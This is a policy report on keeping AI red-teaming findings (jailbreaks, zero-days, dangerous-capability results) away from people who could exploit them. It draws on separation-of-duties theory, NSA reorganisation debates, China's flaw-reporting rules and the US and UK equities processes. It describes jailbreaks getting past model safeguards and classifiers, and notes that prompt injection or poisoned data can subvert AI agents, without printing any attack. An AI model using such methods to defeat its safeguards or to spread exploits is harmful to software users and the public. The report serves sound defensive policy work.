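# Keeping AI red-teamers separate from those who could exploit what they find

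## What AI red-teamers find, and who could turn it into an attack

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find weaknesses that need fixing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency (NSA) had teams play the attacker against classified computer systems, and the rest of the computer security industry took up the practice. Few AI researchers knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Leading developers now red-team their own models and also bring in outsiders to do it.

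A red-teamer may be a person, a firm or an AI agent. A finding is anything the red-teamer learns about the system's weaknesses. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a weakness to cause an effect the system's owner did not permit. Red-teamers often write exploits to prove that a weakness is real.

Nearly all of this work is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) credits the same recent advances in AI with better discovery of software flaws, better exploits and better repair, and expects attackers to gain most in the near term. The AI company Anthropic, explaining which security tasks its models refuse, concedes that breaking into a system looks the same in a legitimate test and in a crime. The difference is who is doing it and under what authorisation. A written finding works equally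 well for anyone who reads it, authorised or not.

### Three kinds of finding

Some findings are flaws in ordinary software, such as a browser or an encryption library. Red-teamers find them with a model's help or in the software around a model. A flaw that the maker does not yet know about, and so has not patched, is called a zero-day. Makers can usually fix such flaws permanently with a small change to the code, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points to exceptions such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors that has no general patch.

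Flaws still take time to fix, and AI has added to the backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected partners, found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Insiders therefore knew of up to 1,282 serious flaws that were still unpatched, though the true number is probably lower, since Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. For one flaw, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, the model had also built an exploit for forging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.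 The maintainers have since fixed that flaw.

Jailbreaks are harder to repair. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards were meant to block. Some unlock a single narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any model.

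A model learns what to refuse from examples. CNAS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so it will always misjudge some wordings. CNAS also shows how quickly confidence in defences can become outdated. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a defence had withstood 1,700 hours of red-teaming with no universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating this sort of weakness as a class and each working prompt as one member of it; a developer may block one prompt without fixing the weakness.

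In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Developers' effort also matters. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four leading models under identical conditions. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and the testers failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. But this was only one round of testing, and within a week Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

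Testers also find evidence of dangerous capabilities, which are harmful things a model can do without any fault in the system, such as carrying a simulated cyberattack from start to finish. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators who receive non-public information from developers spend most of their effort on capabilities, mainly biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

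Those safeguards restrict access to the capability without removing it, so a jailbreak can make it available again. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards or decide not to release the model. Once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can do neither. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that testers find in a closed model today will probably appear in a freely downloadable one before long. An attacker who reads the test results learns which model is worth jailbreaking or stealing, and may not need the model at all if the results include transcripts.

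### Who holds the findings

Laboratory staff hold the most findings, since every report about a model reaches the people who must fix it. Contractors also see some of them. Six outside security firms check the flaws found in Anthropic's scan of open-source software, and researchers submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other organisations. Evaluation firms such as FAR.AI test models for several developers at once.

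Companies also pay independent researchers, called bounty hunters, to report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that researchers must be accepted into a programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and stay silent even after the flaw is fixed. Researchers who refuse these terms have no obvious place to report what they find. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. He still had a working jailbreak that, as far as he could tell, nobody was fixing.

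Government testers also hold findings, among them the UK institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce. Competitors share findings too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. This is useful because a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but each transfer gives more people access to the findings.

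### Four routes from finding to harm

The most direct route to an attack is for red-teamers to use their own findings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers what evaluators learn when a developer lets them retrain a model and inspect its safety classifiers: what harm the model can do, how to get round the safeguards and where the classifiers are weak. An evaluator could deliberately misuse any of these findings. In extreme cases the evaluator could misuse the access itself, which deserves as much attention as the findings because someone with an unguarded model can keep producing new findings.

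A red-teamer who finds a jailbreak can also sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that a malicious researcher has a reason to take a jailbreak to the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid ways to report it.

Findings can be stolen or leaked without any bad intent from the people who hold them. An intruder may copy a report, or an evaluator who works for several laboratories may unknowingly carry knowledge from one to another. Some leaks are deliberate but without criminal intent, as when researchers who feel ignored publish their findings to force a fix or to get even. Anthropic points out that even a security patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can sometimes work backwards from the patch and then attack everyone who has not yet installed it.

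Official reuse differs from the other routes because nobody breaks a rule. The finder's employer, or a state that receives the report, decides to use the finding for espionage or attack. Background checks and access logs do little to prevent this, since everyone involved is doing their assigned job. The channels for it already exist, though their builders meant them for defence. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts of significant jailbreaks and to join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CNAS wants the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computer networks, to run a standing process with CAISI that takes in and reproduces newly reported jailbreaks.

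### What separation means

Security engineers have two old principles for limiting what insiders can do. The first is separation of duties, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its *SoD* glossary entry as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. An organisation can enforce this statically, by specifying pairs of roles that no one person may hold, or dynamically, by checking at the moment of access. The two-person rule is dynamic because it lets any authorised user begin an operation but requires a different authorised user to finish it. The second principle is least privilege, which NIST's *least privilege* entry defines as restricting each user's access to the minimum necessary for the assigned task. Practitioners usually add a time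 limit, so that the access ends when the task does.

Both principles work better for controlling access than for controlling findings. A bank can require two signatures because it controls how payments are made, but a jailbreak is a piece of text, and anyone who has read it can use it later, alone and from home. Separation of duties can mean that two people must approve a session with an unguarded model, and that the person who finds a flaw can't decide alone what happens to it. Formal models of separation also take account of what a person has already seen, but no rule can remove that knowledge.

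Separating evaluators from attackers is different from making them independent of the developer, though the two are easily confused and independence gets far more attention in AI policy. Independence is meant to keep the developer's interests from biasing an assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one way to strengthen outside scrutiny, which is to give independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and non-public information comparable to an employee's. That may well produce more honest assessments, but it also adds people who could leak. An independent evaluator might share an office with a team that sells exploits, while a laboratory's own employee, who has strong incentives to flatter the product, might have no contact with anyone who attacks computers. The two goals can conflict, and a rule written for one should not be assumed to achieve the other.

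### One finding, twenty holders

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an evaluation firm finds a prompt that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse. Everyone behaves properly from then on. The table shows how many people can read the working prompt at each step.

| Step | New holders | Number added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The tester | 1 | 1 |
| Report | A colleague who reproduces the result; a manager who signs the report | 2 | 3 |
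| Laboratory | A member of staff who sorts incoming reports; four engineers who build the fix; the head of safeguards | 6 | 9 |
| Contractor storage | Two administrators at the company that hosts the report files | 2 | 11 |
| Government partner | A liaison officer; four testers who check the fix; an analyst at a second agency who receives a copy | 6 | 17 |
| Publication | Two outside reviewers and an editor, who see the full draft | 3 | 20 |

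The published version leaves out the prompt, so its readers do not count, although a skilled reader might reconstruct it from the description. The chain is plausible. The real Amazon report reached the US government and Anthropic within days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic then showed it to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Moussouris thought the government had overreacted to it.

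Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 20 holders has an independent 1% chance per year of misusing or losing the finding. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Under strict least privilege, only the tester, the colleague who reproduces the finding, the four engineers and the four government testers would have the working prompt, because the other ten could do their jobs with a summary or an encrypted file. With ten holders, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

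In practice, some people are riskier than others, and a quick patch shortens the period that matters. The larger problem is that official reuse depends on what the second agency does, so it can't be treated like a 1% accident. If that agency attacks computer systems, one analyst's copy may matter more than the other nineteen. Even if the analyst gets only a summary, the four government testers still have the prompt and work for the same state.

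People take four main positions on what to do about this. One would put red-teaming in organisations that have no attacking mission and share no staff or files with those that do. Another would keep both jobs in one organisation, which would decide whether to report each finding for repair or keep it for use. A third would focus on controlling who can open which model or file, for how long and under whose supervision, more than on which organisation people belong to. The last would share findings widely and soon, because its supporters think that attackers will discover most of them anyway and that secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about them.

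## The case for separate organisations

The case for separate organisations starts from separation of duties, a principle older than computing. Between 1975 and 1989 computer scientists turned the principle into explicit rules, and the US government's standard catalogue of security controls now includes a version of it.

### Rules for dividing a dangerous task

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends separation of privilege, which means building a lock that needs two keys. Different people or organisations can then hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The paper's examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

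David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to business records in 1987. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, which summarises their model, explains that most companies care more about keeping their accounts accurate than keeping them secret. Clark and Wilson therefore concentrated on integrity, meaning that the records match reality. Under their rule, no single person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. In a purchasing department, for instance, one clerk might order the goods, another confirm that they arrived and a third pay the invoice. A clerk who invents a supplier then can't collect the money without a colleague's help.

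*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a different rule, which British financial firms already had to follow by law. An analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. In the model, a firm keeps one dataset per client and groups competing clients into a conflict-of-interest class. Each analyst may open at most one dataset in each class. A new analyst may open any dataset first. If she opens Oil Company A's files, she may still open a bank's, because banks and oil companies don't compete, but she can no longer open Oil Company B's. Another rule stops her from copying Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Oil Company B might read them.

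This is the closest of the classic rules to what red-teaming needs, because access depends on what a person already knows. For each AI model, a conflict class could contain two datasets, one of unfixed weaknesses and one of plans for attacks that would exploit them. Nobody who had opened one could open the other. But the system only records what people open on the computer, so a member of the attack team who hears about a jailbreak over lunch would keep their access to the attack plans.

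Separation of duties also appears as control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. An organisation must identify and document which duties need separating, then set people's access to match. For example, the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit logs, since someone with both jobs could grant themselves access and delete the record of it. Because each organisation draws up its own list of duties, an evaluation firm could fully comply with AC-5 without listing testing models and attacking computers as duties to separate.

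### Why a finding is harder to divide than a payment

Someone who knows a jailbreak can use it alone, whereas a payment can require a second person's signature. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem of controlling what people do with information once they have it, which they called putting strings on information. For example, a taxpayer wants her adviser to see her income but not to pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. A "Top Secret" stamp is one such string, and it works mainly because the penalties for ignoring it are severe. Few computer systems at the time tried to impose such limits, and their mechanisms were incomplete. The problem remains, and NIST warns in its current catalogue of security controls that organisations can directly protect information only while it is inside their own system.

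Some findings are of little use without access to the affected system, such as a jailbreak for a model available only to selected partners or a flaw in a closed network. In those cases, one organisation can hold the finding and another can control access to the system. This separation doesn't help with a public chatbot or a widely used browser, because anyone can get access.

Misuse can be far more likely when any one person can act alone than when two must act together. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a payment needs two people, and each independently has a 1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year. The chance that both do is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 20 people hold a working jailbreak that any of them could use alone, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of misusing it that year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.995)²⁰, or about 9.5%. Each of them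 is half as likely to turn dishonest as each person handling the payment, yet the harm is about 950 times more likely. Requiring a third person to approve the payment would reduce the risk of fraud, but giving the jailbreak to a twenty-first person would increase the risk of misuse.

Both calculations assume that one person's betrayal doesn't affect the chance of another's, which is doubtful. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, think the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile intelligence service. A service that has recruited one signatory can use him to reach the other. If the other then has a 20% chance of turning, the chance of collusion is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%, which is 20 times the earlier figure.

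If each of the 20 holders still has a 0.5% risk of turning, such links make it less likely that anyone turns, because betrayals would tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either all 20 turn or none do, the chance is 0.5%. But a recruiting campaign would also raise each person's risk. If that risk were 2% and the holders acted independently, the chance that at least one turns would be about 33%.

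AI agents weaken the independence assumption further. Martin and Mercer point out that outsiders can subvert an AI system with hidden prompts or poisoned training data. If two copies of one model act as the two key-holders, a prompt that subverts one will probably subvert the other, so the second key adds very little protection.

Putting key-holders in different organisations is one way to keep them independent, because they answer to different managers and nobody can order both to cooperate. It doesn't stop a single tester from selling what he knows. The better reason for separate organisations is the risk of official reuse, in which an agency exploits what its own testers find. That risk depends more on the agency's policy than on anyone's honesty.

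In the hypothetical chain of 20 holders in the previous section, one was an analyst at a second government agency. Suppose this agency attacks computer systems and has a 30% chance of deciding to use the finding. The chance of harm from either the agency or an individual holder is then 1 − (0.995)²⁰ × 0.7, or about 37%. If the government's testers work for a body that can't pass findings to the attackers, the analyst never gets a copy, which leaves 19 holders and lowers the chance to about 9%. Separation removes most of the risk in this example, although it hardly changes the part that comes from individuals. If the agency had only a 1% chance of using the finding, separation would make very little difference, so the case depends on how willing the agency is to exploit what it receives.

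### Proposals to divide the NSA

The NSA has long had two jobs, intercepting foreign communications and protecting American ones. In 2013 its Information Assurance Directorate did most of the protecting. That year the President's Review Group, a five-member panel President Obama set up after Edward Snowden's leaks, recommended making the directorate a separate agency within the Department of Defense. One general led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's unit for operations in computer networks, and the group wanted a different person to run each. It doubted that anyone starting from scratch would have created the existing arrangement.

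One of the group's main concerns was a conflict of interest at the NSA. Attackers who have found a way into a product may not want it patched, and at the NSA they worked for the same director as the people responsible for getting it fixed. The attackers' successes were also easier to see, because break-ins produce intelligence that senior managers read and steady defensive work rarely produces anything as dramatic. Outside the agency, experts the group consulted described a lack of trust in the NSA's commitment to defence. This mattered because private companies own most of the systems that need defending. An AI developer deciding whether to give a government tester a working jailbreak could have the same doubt.

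The group thought that changes in technology had sharpened the conflict. When armed forces mostly used their own equipment, they could repair it in secret and go on exploiting weaknesses elsewhere. Now soldiers and civilians use the same commercial software. A patch has to reach many owners outside the chain of command, and telling them usually also tips off adversaries. The government therefore often has to choose between fixing a flaw for everyone and keeping it for attack. A government that does both jobs can make that choice through an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw to its maker or keep it.

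This reasoning applies directly to flaws that AI models find in browsers and encryption libraries. It applies less well to jailbreaks of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards without telling customers what was wrong. But somebody still has to tell the developer about the jailbreak, and an agency that finds it useful has a reason to keep quiet.

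The proposed separation was also only partial. The new agency would have stopped reporting through intelligence channels, but the Secretary of Defense would still have been in charge of both the attackers and the defenders. The group would have preferred to make the directorate the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber work, but it expected Congress to oppose taking the directorate out of the defence budget. It conceded that no structural reform is a perfect safeguard and claimed only that such reforms could make restraint more likely.

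Schneier (2014), a security technologist, proposed in *It's Time to Break Up the NSA* that the attackers be moved instead. Cyber Command would take over the NSA's Tailored Access Operations group, which broke into foreign targets' computers, and would become fully independent of the NSA. The FBI would take over all surveillance of Americans. The rest of the NSA would put the security of communications ahead of eavesdropping. He did not object to targeted hacking itself, and called the group's work the best of the NSA. His strongest criticism was of BULLRUN, an NSA programme that tried to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. The NSA had a duty to protect communications, and through BULLRUN it was making them less secure.

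Schneier's plan leaves more of the conflict in place than the Review Group's, because eavesdroppers also benefit from unpatched flaws and would still share an agency with the defenders. He relied on a change of priorities to restrain them, which a later director could reverse. But his plan puts the most aggressive operations under openly military command, and he argued that the NSA could then do its protective work without secrecy.

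Neither plan went ahead in this form. In 2016 the NSA instead combined the two sides (emptywheel, *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation*, 2016).

### China's 48-hour reporting rule

China has gone furthest in requiring companies to tell the state about flaws before they are fixed. Under a rule that took effect in September 2021, companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The duty seems to extend to flaws in other companies' products. Regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report the flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* lists the 48-hour deadline as current law.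 A company that uses an AI model to find flaws in its products would presumably have to report those too.

Parts of the rule resemble coordinated disclosure, in which researchers usually tell the maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release code demonstrating an attack. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* adds that the rule encourages companies to reward people who report flaws. The United States has no equivalent duty to tell the government, and researchers there report to companies voluntarily.

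The sharing that follows a company's report is more worrying. The industry ministry must share the data with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC gives partner organisations access to its own database of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include Topsec, a Chinese military contractor with a reported connection to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. The Ministry of State Security conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). In testimony to that commission, Kozy (2022), a former FBI employee, attributed improvements in the ministry's exploits and tools to the 13th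 Bureau's place in China's system for finding flaws.

The intelligence ministry also gets flaws more directly, through a separate database that it runs with support from 151 private companies. To join the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, at least five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for every tier and calculated that the companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Nobody outside the system can count the actual submissions. Cary and Del Rosso judge that the ministry almost certainly evaluates the flaws for offensive use.

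There is some evidence that China's Ministry of State Security uses reported software flaws for hacking. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed when the ministry's vulnerability database published flaws. It concluded that the ministry had probably passed serious ones to its hacking teams and delayed their publication. The ministry then wiped the historical data from its website. After a 2021 rule required companies to report flaws to the Chinese government, Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the rule a likely cause, though it had less than a year of data.

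Another sign is the drop in published flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. CNCERT/CC's database for these systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. CNCERT/CC should publish flaws once patches come out, so Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry was not telling manufacturers about the flaws it received. One foreign firm told Cary and Del Rosso that it was submitting its own flaws but getting no reports from other researchers in return.

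Most of this evidence concerns who can read the reports and what those readers have done with similar ones. It doesn't trace a particular flaw from the mandatory system to an attack. The system may also help defenders, since security companies that see the reports could detect attacks before a patch exists, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm how many companies see them. Still, an intelligence service with a record of using such flaws gets early access to reports that companies had to make. Outsiders are unlikely to get a much clearer warning about official reuse.

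### Duties to share findings

The Chinese case is also awkward for supporters of separation, because China has separate organisations. The ministry that collects the reports regulates industry, and CNCERT/CC has a defensive mission, but a duty to share connects them to the attackers. The two sides also have suppliers in common. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the industry ministry's five databases, and 48 of the 103 companies on them also contribute to the intelligence ministry's database. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise shared mechanisms because each one is a possible path for information, and a contractor that works for both sides is such a mechanism.

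Hacking contests seem to be another way for exploits to reach people who would use them. Lawfare reports that employees of i-SOON, a Chinese cyberespionage contractor, believed that provincial branches of the security agencies passed exploits from a contest called the Tianfu Cup to contractors. If they were right, the contestants' independence from the security agencies did not keep the exploits from being passed on.

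Democracies also face pressure to share findings. The Review Group wrote that collaboration between attackers and defenders "could and must occur" after a split, because each side learns from the other's work. In the United States, CNAS has proposed that the NSA and CAISI receive jailbreaks jointly, which would create a permanent channel for sharing. If every unfixed finding passed through it, separate names and budgets would do little to keep those findings from people who could exploit them.

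A sensible compromise would let attackers teach defenders how they break into systems and let defenders publish general lessons, but the defensive body would keep the details of a weakness to itself until it was fixed. Brewer and Nash's model similarly lets sanitised information circulate freely once nobody can tell which company it came from. Sanitising a flaw is harder, because a description detailed enough to be useful may let a skilled reader find the flaw again. The compromise would also need legal force, so that a minister could not order the defensive body to hand over its files.

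### The shortage of skilled people

Separation also divides a small pool of talent. A War on the Rocks analysis of Chinese hackers found that a small group of researchers made major contributions, and that they belonged to the companies that send the most flaws to the Ministry of State Security. On Lawfare's podcast, Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council called vulnerability research a highly manual field in which headcount matters. According to Uren's *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (2025), her report suggests that the United States needs a stronger supply of exploits to stay competitive. A government that follows this advice will hire attackers from the same pool that a separate defensive body needs.

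Brewer and Nash proved that a wall requires at least as many people as there are datasets in the largest conflict class. If each class contains only "defend this model" and "attack with this model", two people are enough in principle, however many models there are, because one can do all the defending and the other all the attacking. A firm that also walled off five competing laboratories' secrets from one another would need at least five. These numbers are small, so the minimum headcount is not much of an objection.

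In practice the wall is a greater burden than the minimum suggests, because it makes people hard to replace. Brewer and Nash describe a manager who wants an analyst to cover for a sick colleague. Whether the analyst may do so depends on which files she has already opened. They also note that if everyone chooses the same company's files, nobody may be left to work on its competitor. The equivalent risk for red-teaming is that the best people choose attack, which the Review Group thought brought more visible success, and leave the defensive body understaffed.

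Restrictions on individual testers need not be permanent. Once a flaw has a patch and most users have installed it, a tester's knowledge of the flaw is much less useful to an attacker. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, although the backlog from Anthropic's scan of open-source software suggests that many flaws now wait far longer. A tester who moves to an attacking agency could stay away from the products he tested until their makers have fixed what he found. He would keep his skill, which no cooling-off period can remove, and his general knowledge of where a developer's safeguards tend to be weak.

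AI may also ease the shortage. Bernsen was speaking in 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of flaws. Unlike a person, an AI agent can also start afresh with no record of earlier sessions, so one model could test a system for defenders and later work for attackers without carrying the findings across, provided that nobody gives it the old logs or trains it on them. Checking findings and getting them fixed are probably now the harder jobs to fill. Attackers have little use for people who write patches, so a purely defensive body would face less competition for them than for people who find flaws.

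## The case for one organisation that weighs each finding

Supporters of a combined organisation think that separating attackers from defenders would make the defenders less effective. People who break into computers for a living know which weaknesses matter, and an agency that employs both sides can consult both before it decides whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. The United States and Britain combine the two sides in their signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications. Both governments have published their rules for deciding whether to report a flaw.

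### Attackers as judges of danger

It is often hard to tell how dangerous a flaw is until someone tries to exploit it. Jay Gazlay manages vulnerabilities at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. In October 2026 he said his team had used an advanced AI model to turn a minor flaw that could only knock a system out of service into one that lets an attacker run commands on it. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that he wants proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act, because he thinks most flaws never need a patch.

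People who write exploits every day are well placed to provide this proof, and they can lend defenders their tools. But CISA doesn't break into foreign networks, and its team was able to provide the proof with an AI model. If AI keeps making exploits easier to write, defenders will have less need for colleagues who carry out attacks.

Supporters also think that some flaws are worth keeping secret. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, argued that the government needs a few of them to watch very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. He called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). On this view, neither a purely defensive body nor a purely offensive one could weigh them well, because the first would report everything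 and the second almost nothing.

Attackers don't always want to keep a flaw secret, since their own government runs the same software. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's maker.

### How the NSA and GCHQ combined the two jobs

In February 2016, the NSA announced that it would merge its Information Assurance Directorate and its spying counterpart, the Signals Intelligence Directorate, into a single Directorate of Operations. The President's Review Group had recommended a split a little over two years earlier. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, had complained of granite walls between the two groups.

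The NSA partly reversed the merger in October 2019, when it opened a Cybersecurity Directorate led by Anne Neuberger. The directorate had a public role, but it stayed inside the NSA and used the agency's foreign intelligence. The NSA said it wanted to reinvigorate its defensive mission, which suggests that defence had weakened after the merger. Even people who want one organisation may therefore need to give defenders their own leader.

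In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit for the report. The agency also warns the public about flaws that others find. In October 2026 it advised organisations to take their websites offline if they couldn't immediately fix new flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. Researchers using AI models had already reported those flaws to PHP's maintainers in August. The Windows case is better evidence of restraint, because the NSA disclosed a flaw that it could have exploited.

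Britain made a similar choice when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016. The centre brought together several defensive bodies, including the information security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government put it inside GCHQ rather than making it independent, so that a public-facing organisation could draw on the agency's secret expertise. The NCSC has its own chief executive, who answers to GCHQ's director.

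### The American process, step by step

The US government began its Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010 and kept most of the details secret for years. It published a full charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern at the time about classified hacking tools that had escaped the government's control and that others had used in attacks around the world.

The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. Agencies may keep a flaw only if they can show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Suppose that an NSA team finds a zero-day in a popular office router and wants to keep it. The charter sets out these steps:

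1. The NSA submits the flaw as soon as practicable, with a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it. Any agency that learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known must do the same.
2. The executive secretariat, an office that the NSA itself runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. An agency with a stake in the decision, known as an equity, has five business days to agree or object.
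4. If an agency objects, it has seven business days to discuss the case with the NSA and the secretariat.
5. If they still disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't.
6. An agency with a stake may contest the result, which sends the dispute up to the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA tells the router's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

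Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, directs the process.

The board weighs four kinds of interest. On defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. On operations, it considers what the government could learn or do with the flaw, and whether it could get the same result another way. The other two interests are relations with industry and relations with other countries, and the board considers what would happen to each if people learned that the government had known about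 the flaw.

One defensive question is whether enough users would install a patch. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, so disclosure may do more harm than good if most users never update. Many owners never update their routers, which could favour keeping the router flaw secret. But the lack of updates also makes the flaw more useful to a spy, which is a reason to distrust this argument when a spy makes it.

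The board has options between full disclosure and secrecy. It can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or warn allied governments in secret. The government might advise owners of the router to turn off remote administration, although a good attacker could use that advice as a clue to the flaw.

The charter exempts flaws from the board's review if agencies hold them under agreements with partners or use them in certain sensitive operations, and it describes these categories only in a classified annex. Agencies report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many there are. Flaws from open, unclassified, federally funded research also need no review, though the secretariat must be told about them. The partner exemption is probably the most worrying, because a company that sells a flaw to an agency can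 require secrecy in the contract.

### The British process

GCHQ (2018) published its own equities process a year after the American charter. Under a similar test, GCHQ keeps a flaw secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", as Tech Monitor quotes it. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said another possible reason for secrecy is that disclosure might leave the product's users less secure.

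In Britain, a technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence examines each flaw first. Cases that need more discussion go to an Equity Board, which may also include other departments. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the board's chair is usually a senior NCSC official and answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive chairs an oversight committee above the board, and in exceptional cases can take a decision to GCHQ's director and then to the foreign secretary.

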